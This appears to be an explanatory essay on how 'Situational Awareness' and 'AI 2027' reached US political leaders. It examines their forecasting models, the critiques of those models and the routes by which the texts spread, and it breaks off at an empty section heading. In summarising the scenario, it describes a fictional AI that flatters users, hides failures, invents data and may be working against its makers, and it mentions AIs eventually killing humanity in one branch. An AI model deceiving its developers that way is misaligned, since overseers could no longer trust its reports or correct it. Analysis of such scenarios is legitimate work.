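# How AI Scenarios and Long Essays Reach Political Leaders

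## What the documents are and the ideas they assume

Between 2024 and 2026, people in and around the White House read two long documents about the future of artificial intelligence. *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a series of essays by Aschenbrenner, a young researcher whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had fired two months earlier. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a story in dated chapters in which AI overtakes humans in less than three years. Both appeared online for free, without the backing of a publisher, journal or government office.

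Governments appoint commissions that write many official reports on AI. One US commission's draft final report proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council chaired by the vice president, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership*. Yet a vice president made news for reading a story about AI instead. JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

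Journalists don't report on the official papers that officials read every week, so unusual reading looks more common than it is. That may be part of the explanation, but the two documents also stand out among similar essays. Many long, dense essays on AI risk appear every year, as Fortune noted in a profile of Aschenbrenner, and most disappear after a brief debate in niche forums.

### The two documents

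On 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner released what Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) calls a "book-sized manuscript". It has five chapters, 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He had joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems far smarter than people, in 2023. OpenAI fired him the next April, officially for leaking internal information. He says the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's security against foreign spies badly inadequate. OpenAI denies this. He launched a hedge fund based on the same thesis at the same time as the essays, and Fortune found that this led some former colleagues to see the essays as a sales pitch. The fund did very well at first. By December 2026, it had sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel after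 steep losses, according to The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026).

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that human-level AI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", which he bases on a trendline. He counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power companies use to train AI grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and the efficiency of their algorithms by another half, for a combined tenfold gain each year. He adds what he calls "unhobbling" gains, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out a task by itself. Gains like these took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, and he expects another jump of that size by 2027.

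In the chapter *IV. The Project* he both predicts what the US government will do and recommends how it should do it. He describes his main claim, that the government will take charge of building advanced AI by 2027 or 2028 whether anyone likes it or not, as "not normative, but descriptive." But he also calls the government project the only sane option available and sets out a fairly full programme for it. He wants Washington to vet and guard the researchers, and to bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies, on the model of the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own most advanced projects, and he thinks all this should start early.

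Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, and previously worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Of his co-authors, Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

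In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in early 2027, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's AIs then improve themselves so fast that by the end of the year they far surpass every human expert, and there are signs that they are working against their makers. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to race on or slow down, and the story has an ending for each choice. If the committeeichooses to race, the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. If it chooses to slow down, the company spends a few months on a safer design, which happens to work. Five supplements contain the numerical work on computing power, security, the timing and speed of AI progress, and the goals an AI might acquire.

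The scenario's main claim is that superhuman AI will, over the next decade, change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. Readers may still draw a policy lesson from it, because the story branches and one branch ends in extinction, but that lesson is less clear than it looks. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (episode *50*, 2026) that the team had tried to write a longer and sturdier slowdown but could not make the politics realistic, and that even the hopeful ending depends on luck. The group did offer advice in 2026 in a successor, *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project describes as illustrating its recommendation to US policymakers. Axios reported that the group calls in it for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would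 delay the most powerful systems until 2040.

### The ideas both documents take for granted

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, such as a program that could take over any job done at a computer, from bookkeeping to designing drugs. Definitions vary. Kannegieter takes Aschenbrenner to mean AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have used a stricter definition, under which AGI must beat the top human experts at practically every mental task. Forecast dates depend on which definition is used. In the forecasts Lifland described to AXRP, the midpoint estimates for an AI that automates programming and for AGI in the strict sense are three years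 apart, so people who disagree about when AGI will come may only be using different definitions.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Lifland's rule of thumb is that the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median human. In chess, the AI would beat the world champion by twice the margin by which the champion beats an ordinary person. The word has since moved from essays into government. In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord, which Robles (2026) described using the term in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

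The intelligence explosion is the stage between AGI and superintelligence, when AI ability rises rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AGIs making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain.

Kokotajlo and colleagues pay more attention to bottlenecks, and they put numbers on the loop. In their scenario, AI assistance makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. By March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which they equate with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic research is only four times as fast, because extra programming labour brings diminishing returns. By June it is ten times as fast,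 but AI progress as a whole is only about five times as fast, because roughly half of it comes from adding computing power, and better software does not make chips arrive sooner.

Most of what is alarming in either document depends on whether this loop can overcome its bottlenecks. If it can't, AGI in 2027 would still be an enormous economic event, but it wouldn't lead to superintelligence within a year, and governments would have much less reason to hurry. Kokotajlo and colleagues were very uncertain about the pace, and thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In his AXRP interview, Lifland gave a midpoint of two years for getting from automated programming to superintelligence, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

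Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Agent-3 illustrates how this might look to the company that built it. It flatters users, covers up evidence of failure and, early in its training, sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer with more training, but OpenBrain's staff cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying, because they can observe only its behavior, not its goals.

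A timeline is a forecast of when some AI milestone will arrive, and a careful one spreads probability over many years. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can do, only faster and more cheaply. The most likely year was 2027 or 2028, depending on the forecaster, while the year by which each gave the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived ranged from 2028 to 2030. The 50% dates are later because the milestone could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much sooner than 2027.

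### Four kinds of document

In an essay, an author argues from premises to a conclusion, and a sceptic can dispute the premises. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote one called "Machines of Loving Grace". The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) classed it with Aschenbrenner's work as a manifesto. A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one way the future could go, told as a story. Readers can judge whether the events are believable, but there is no conclusion to refute. The same column called *AI 2027* "rigorously researched" science fiction. A forecast gives probabilities. One forecast of a single event proves little, but anyone can score a forecaster over many events. An official report summarises evidence on behalf of an institution, usually with recommendations, and much of its authority comes from whoever signed it.

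Neither of the two documents is an official report, and each mixes the other three kinds. Aschenbrenner opens with an argument about trendlines. By the chapter on the government project, he has turned to narrative: "Somewhere around 26/27 or so, the mood in Washington will become somber." He has the intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. These are forecasts of a sort, but he gives no probabilities, so readers can only guess how sure he is from phrases like "or so." He concedes in *IV. The Project* that the account is "extremely abbreviated" and that a lot depends on how a consensus forms.

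Kokotajlo and colleagues separate the layers more. The story is the main text, a panel beside it shows numerical forecasts that change as the reader scrolls, and the arguments are in expandable boxes and supplements. The layers can differ, and the story is the one people retell. In the racing branch, for example, the bioweapon works and humanity goes extinct. But when asked whether misaligned AI would kill all humans, Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance below 50% and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the text. They had little choice, since the story had to show one outcome or the other, but people who read only the story don't learn how likely the team thought extinction was.

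### What it means to reach a leader

News reports tend to run together several things that can happen between a document and a politician. They form a rough ladder:

1. The leader heard of it, perhaps from an aide or a friend.
2. The leader read it, or a good part of it.
3. The leader believed it, in the sense of changing an opinion because of it.
4. The leader repeated it in a speech, an interview or a memo, with or without credit.
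5. The leader acted on it, so that some decision came out differently from how it would have without the document.

Evidence of a text's influence is scarcer for belief than for reading, and scarcest for action. A politician can tell an interviewer that they read something. Belief is harder to establish because it is private, and people who already agreed with a text will praise it as warmly as people it persuaded. Showing that a text led to an action requires knowing what would have happened without it.

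Not everyone goes through these stages in order. Past players of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise include congressional staffers, according to its *About Us* page. The game takes four hours and starts from April 2027 of the scenario, so a staffer could learn the premise without reading the scenario. People can also use a document without believing it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried in Fortune that people in Washington who already wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay for that purpose, whatever Aschenbrenner thought.

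Many striking reports rank fairly low on this ladder. Fortune found that policymakers and national security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around, which puts some of them on the first rung and probably the second. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media, which counts as repetition by someone close to a leader. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which appears to be a case of the fifth rung. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions this recommendation alongside Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto", but also notes that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing such a project for years, so the commissioners could have come across the idea without him.

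Shared wording is weak evidence too. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that "we will have superintelligence, in the true sense of the word". Kokotajlo and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, using almost the same phrase to describe the company's ambitions. Altman may have picked it up from Aschenbrenner's essay, or both men may have picked it up at OpenAI, where their time had overlapped.

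## How a forecast is turned into an essay or a scenario

Aschenbrenner's essay rests on eight premises, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. He argues that computing power for training AI keeps growing, algorithms keep getting more efficient, and developers keep removing practical limits on what models can do. Together these produce AGI by about 2027. AGI automates AI research, and automated research soon produces superintelligence. Superintelligence gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage, so the US government takes charge of building it. Almost all of his measurements support the first three premises. For the last two, he reasons from the precedents of the Gulf War and Covid.

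### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner can add up orders of magnitude (half of one is a factor of about three), and he puts better algorithms into the same count as computing power. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, he treats it like having ten times as many chips, and he calls the combined total "effective compute". Over four years, his two yearly trends add up to:

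(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much effective compute

But his first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, gives a best guess of about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, for the four years after GPT-4.

| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
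| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

His best guess for algorithms is two orders of magnitude, which leaves three for computing power, a figure he calls only plausible. It would take a cluster of chips costing $100 billion or more. (OpenAI says it finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, and counting from then would give five years and so five orders of magnitude, but he counts four years.) The extra factor of ten matters because he wants to show that the next jump will be as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and four orders of magnitude would fall outside the range he gives for that jump.

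The figures for past progress are the best-supported part of the essay. Aschenbrenner uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which imply that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as GPT-2. For algorithms, the best data come from image recognition, where researchers published their methods and efficiency roughly tripled each year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but that estimate is less certain because the leading companies had stopped publishing their gains.

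The gains from what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling" are harder to measure. Asking a model to reason step by step can improve its results on mathematics problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. On a set of tasks run by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-4's score rose from 5% to nearly 40% with better training and tools around the same base model. Aschenbrenner admits that he can't put these gains on the same scale as the others, and he leaves them out of the total. His argument still relies heavily on them, because they are supposed to turn a chatbot into a colleague.

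One of his calculations has little evidence behind it. It applies a ratio measured in a board game to language models, though he does state this as an "if". He supposes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (short chunks of text) a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, while several months of work would take millions, which is four orders of magnitude more. In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, Jones found that 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra thinking could replace one of extra training. If language models followed the same rule, four orders of magnitude of extra thinking would be worth about three of training, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

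Aschenbrenner's step from effective compute to AGI is mostly judgement. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and more of it reliably improves benchmark scores, but he has no curve that relates it to the ability to do a researcher's job. He relies on his comparison of models with schoolchildren, in which another jump as big as the last should reach the level of a PhD or an expert. He calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". His definition of AGI also varies. In one passage AGI can automate basically all remote jobs, and in another it can do the work of an AI researcher. The second definition is narrower, and it is all that his next premise requires.

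Two months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, Kannegieter objected that its claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner had himself named one of the weakest, that progress would continue even though companies were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the internet held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner thought there was "a very real chance things stall out", but he expected companies to find a way around the shortage because people in the industry were confident and earlier predictions that progress would stall had been wrong.

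In an addendum, he explains why he put so much weight on this decade. He used to think that nobody could know which year AGI would arrive, so the probability should be spread thinly over many years. He came to think that the uncertainty was about how many orders of magnitude AGI needs. He estimated that the world would get through more than ten of them in the 2020s and then slow down sharply, because nobody can keep multiplying spending once a cluster costs a noticeable share of GDP. This is one of the better arguments in the essay, and it also implies that if AGI doesn't come within five to ten years, it may be a long way off. Readers can easily miss that implication because the essay's best-known claim is about 2027.

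### From AGI to a government project

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that companies could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers by about the end of 2027, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He rounds this to a million times more research effort but assumes that it would speed up progress only tenfold, which gives a decade of progress in a year. His conclusion depends on that tenfold assumption, so the exact number of automated researchers hardly matters.

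He thinks the main obstacle is computing power for experiments. A million times more researchers would share the same chips, and many would sit waiting for results. He argues that they would use the chips at least ten times better, by avoiding bugs, running small experiments first and developing superhuman intuition about what will work. His evidence is informal. Colleagues told him that getting experiments right the first time could save three to ten times the computing power on most projects, and he notes that some human researchers achieve ten times as much as others with the same resources.

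The objection Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury. If extra research effort speeds up progress so much, why do the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to the leading companies' models? Aschenbrenner also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which could delay the speedup to 2028.

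Other researchers have since studied this link on its own. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, points out that better software can improve AI on existing chips, so this kind of progress would not have to wait for new factories. A report by Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) focuses on the transition from AGI to superintelligence. The premise is now a respectable research question, but the tenfold figure is still Aschenbrenner's judgement.

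*The Free World Must Prevail* bases its military premise on an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 3,000. The essay argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The war is good evidence that a lead of decades wins battles, but one year could be worth decades only if superintelligence speeds up military research as much as the essay expects. Weapons also need factories and testing, which AI research mostly does not. The essay further claims that the leader could even disable a rival's nuclear forces, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles. No data support this claim, and the essay concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or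 what frictions could slow progress.

*IV. The Project* offers two precedents for the government project. In early 2020 American officials dismissed Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb effort was slower to start. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government acts late and then all at once. But it eventually acted in both of the cases he chose, so they can't show how often it sees a threat coming and does little.

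### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time. They started with the period up to the middle of 2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They say they had no particular ending in mind. The first ending they finished was the one in which the race continues. They later added the slowdown ending, which took several attempts, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

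About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. The reviewers included dozens of experts on AI policy and on the technology, though some reviewers saw only parts of the text. Exercises and reviews can reveal events that make no sense, such as a government ignoring an obvious theft, but they can't show that a sequence of events is likely. The team's best evidence that the method can work is a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. He got many things wrong, but he anticipated American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step.

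Writing this way keeps each period consistent with the one before, but it also makes every choice a fixed fact for the next chapter. By the time the writers reached 2027 in the story, they were building on nearly two years of invented events. The five supplements contain the numbers meant to constrain those choices. The timelines supplement estimates when AI will take over programming, and the takeoff supplement estimates how fast AI will improve after that.

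### The timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a company will have a superhuman coder. They define this as the company being able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Both of their forecasting methods start from work by METR.

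METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, by how long those tasks take a skilled human. In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning it succeeded at about 80% of tasks that would take a person 15 minutes. In their simpler method, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long the time horizon would have to keep doubling before an AI became a superhuman coder. Their central estimate was that it doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about a month and a half of work, or 250 hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of ten years of work, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones.

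Ten doublings at a steady 4.5 months each take 45 months, which leads to the end of 2028. But the forecasters gave a 40 to 45% chance to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

Ten doublings then take about 29 months, so AI reaches the same threshold around August 2027. The model then adds time for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtracts a little because companies have better AI internally than they release, and allows for AI speeding up its own development. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a spread of dates.

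Lifland gave more weight to the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of short AI research tasks. The forecasters then estimate how much more progress is needed to get from that system to a superhuman coder. Two of the three sets of estimates are their own, and the third comes from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

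| Median months needed, at the 2024 pace of progress | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they have overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

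The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. Each entry has a wide range. Lifland's 80% interval for the first gap, for example, runs from two months to twelve years.

These are months at the 2024 pace, and the model shortens them with a multiplier on research speed. A multiplier of 5 would mean better algorithms arrive five times as fast as without AI's help. Jurkovic's median estimate of the multiplier once a superhuman coder exists was 5.5 (80% interval 2 to 20), and Lifland's was 8.5 (80% interval 2.5 to 40). The multiplier doesn't affect the half of AI progress that comes from computing power, so with Lifland's 8.5, overall progress is (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75 times as fast. The multiplier starts near 1 and climbs as AI closes the gaps, so the last gaps take much less time than the table lists.

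The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the model, such as wars and regulation, they moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch's forecasters explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that they added about a year because governments might intervene, and the leading companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their top priority.

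### From the supplement to March 2027

In the story, the superhuman coder becomes Agent-3. It arrives in March 2027 and belongs to OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the company to avoid singling out a real one. These details let the story continue, because a company with a narrow lead has something to lose by slowing down, and spies can steal a model that belongs to one company.

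This passage keeps some of the supplement. Agent-3 still works at 30 times human speed, as the definition requires, and the story's fourfold multiplier on algorithmic research is lower than either main forecaster's median, so the story is not simply an exaggeration of the model. But it leaves out the intervals, because its main event can't happen in both 2027 and 2033. March 2027 was one draw from a distribution that, in Lifland's overall forecast, gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050. The story also omits FutureSearch's later dates and the possibility that each doubling takes longer than the last, to which both main forecasters gave a 10% chance.

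A side note in the story explained why the team expected a superhuman coder in early 2027 and showed a graph of time horizons rising along a steep curve. The model had not produced this graph, though the graph seemed to link the model to the narrative.

### The critique of the model and the replies

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, discovered this while checking the model's code and reported it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The graph's caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest data points, which fitted the curve badly. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After plotting it against simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it was not representative of them.

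The more serious problem is the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, regardless of the starting point or how demanding the definition of a superhuman coder is. When titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. A Reddit user lowered the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no uncertainty range for the 10%, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

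Even as an approximation that holds for a few years, the curve needs evidence from those years, and METR had only eleven data points. titotal drew six curves through all or selected parts of that data, each with a plausible story behind it. The predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied under the post, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They kept the curve because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed easier to them than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's updated models put the chance at 25 to 40%, and he estimated that it would stay above 10% even without the curve.

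titotal's criticism of the multiplier was more correct than either side knew at the time. When run backwards, the formula implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithms by only 3 to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they had not had the chance to look deeply into this part. A correction to *Timelines Forecast* in December 2025 disclosed a bug in the code for this formula. The code gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, which moved the model's median about nine months too early. When run backwards, the intended formula also gives a multiplier that approaches 1, as it should.

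Lifland had already made larger changes in May 2025, mostly in response to comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change better accounted for diminishing returns to research. His median forecast moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the simpler method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the other. The team has since replaced the whole model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a new milestone, an AI that the leading company would keep for coding if it had to choose between the AI and its human software engineers.

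Other readers disagreed about how much the flaws mattered. *Comments on AI 2027* objected that lists of gaps have a poor record in AI, because people keep discovering new gaps once the old ones have closed. Lifland and Jurkovic did include an allowance for the unknown, but its size was a guess. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* found titotal too strict in places about how closely each curve should match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but still saw a use for imperfect models, even though its writer had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when first trying the code.

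The dispute was partly about what the model was for. One commenter under titotal's post suggested reading it as a check that the team's worldview was consistent with reasonable assumptions, because the worldview had not come from the model. Lifland partly agreed, writing that he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. Still, Kokotajlo moved his own date back to 2028, in significant part because of the model.

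Lifland also considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on intuition. He hesitated, partly because he thought readers outside his circle of forecasters might then dismiss the work as useless. The warning went up in December 2025, eight months after the story.

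## How the documents spread from the internet to government

JD Vance said in an interview published on 21 May 2025, 48 days after the scenario's release, that he had read it. Lifland's warning appeared later, in December. Ivanka Trump posted about Aschenbrenner's essay 16 weeks after its release. Neither text had an official route into government, so both depended on what people in power already read and listened to, and on whom they knew.

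### AI 2027: seven weeks to the vice president

The launch was less spontaneous than the word "viral" suggests. A New York Times photographer photographed Kokotajlo and Lifland at their Berkeley office on 27 March 2025, a week before the release. The Star in Malaysia ran the Times column about them on 4 April. Alexander announced the scenario to his own large readership in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) on release day, telling everyone "from policymakers to the general public" to absorb the scenario.

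Alexander's post gave readers a reason to trust the lead author, Kokotajlo. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had held up so well that a reader who missed the date might take it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published the scenario. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which meant giving up millions of dollars in shares, according to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. Most politicians can understand why his track record and resignation would make him credible, even though few can judge a forecast of algorithmic progress.

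The AI 2027 team then spent several weeks appearing on podcasts. Kokotajlo went on the New York Times technology show Hard Fork and spoke with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, two shows whose audiences have little in common. He and Alexander talked to Dwarkesh Patel, whose long interviews are popular with people who work in AI. On 15 April he and Lifland discussed the report on a national security law podcast (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). Members of the team also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, which works on science policy.

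Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 views of the Patel interview. 80,000 Hours also gave a figure of about a million visitors, but probably got it from Kokotajlo's team. Nobody knows how many of the visitors finished the story.

The discussion also moved away from what the authors thought mattered. The forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, both poker players, argued on their podcast Risky Business about whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver thought good players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova replied that this is easier in poker, where everyone knows that the others are trying to beat them. The authors enjoyed the exchange but said their overall forecast would be the same if AI were bad at manipulation.

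Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, read the scenario soon after its release. He said he had about two hours of dark thoughts and then went back to writing about tariffs and the new pope. Six weeks later he published an interview with Kokotajlo, transcribed in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). He raised objections that a politician might raise, arguing that even if a superintelligence could design a factory for robot plumbers, somebody would still have to find the land and the supplies. He would bet on five to ten years before such factories were common. Kokotajlo expected them much sooner, because a president afraid of losing to China would clear away the regulations. They discussed jobs, robots and the arms race before they got to AI systems with the wrong goals.

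That was on 15 May. Six days later the Times published Douthat's interview with Vance, recorded at the US embassy in Rome. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to the podcast.

So Vance did not get the argument from Kokotajlo's interview, although he may have heard of *AI 2027* because of it. He did not say when he had read the scenario or who had given it to him. Aides preparing him for Douthat may have looked up the columnist's recent guests and put the text in his briefing papers, in which case he read it partly because Kokotajlo had been on the podcast shortly before him. Or he may have read it weeks earlier, when people in the technology industry were passing it around, and recognised Kokotajlo's name.

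*AI 2027* reached its largest audience later, through a film-like video retelling that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours released in July 2025 and announced in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). The video had passed 10 million views by March 2026, according to *New Video* (2026) by Messinger and Floyd, who work on the channel. By the makers' own count, people watched for 1.4 million hours across the first 8.9 million views, an average of about nine and a half minutes per view for a video that lasts more than half an hour.

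Vance had already read the paper when the video was made, and this helped to promote the video. Its opening includes a clip of him saying he had read the paper, as evidence that politicians in Washington had taken notice. A year later the group gave its next essay to Axios before anyone else, and Axios reminded readers in *First look* (2026) that Vance had read the previous one.

### Situational Awareness: investors first

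When Aschenbrenner's essay came out in June 2024, he already knew some of the people who could spread it, though Fortune wrote that to most people he seemed to come from nowhere. The economist Tyler Cowen had given him a grant when he was 17. Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and the investor Nat Friedman reportedly got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. He had also previewed some of the essay's themes at OpenAI, in a talk to the whole company.

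He released it alongside a four-hour interview with Patel, the same podcaster who later hosted Kokotajlo and Alexander. On 23 June, 19 days after the release, Axios reduced the essay to ten takeaways and called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Kannegieter published his critique on 2 August in Lawfare, which later ran an interview about *AI 2027*. Within two months of the release, people who work on national security had a summary of the essay and a critique of it.

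*America's Superintelligence Project* links to Ivanka Trump's X post about the essay. A number in the link encodes the time of posting, which was 25 September 2024. She held no office then, and her father was a candidate in an election about six weeks away. The post shows that the essay had reached the Trump family, but not how it reached them.

The route through Washington is harder to trace. Fortune reported that founders and investors shared the essay eagerly, but it named none of the officials who passed it around and didn't say how many people read it. Scott Aaronson, Aschenbrenner's former colleague, told the magazine that his first reaction was "Oh man, another one." After reading it, he thought that some general would pick it up and decide to act. He was making a perceptive guess about the audience and did not report that any general had done this.

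Several insiders told Fortune the ideas were not new. One expert on AI governance said Aschenbrenner had taken common wisdom inside the leading AI companies and packaged it well. That may be why the essay was useful to outsiders. An official could have learned the same things from a dozen conversations in San Francisco, but few officials have those conversations, and the essay was free. A former OpenAI researcher gave more credit to timing, because Aschenbrenner told powerful people that America had to beat China when many of them already thought so.

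He did not win over everyone who shared his background. One former OpenAI researcher said that some people who worry about AI risk "basically think he sold out." Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad to see them spread.

### Staff and briefings

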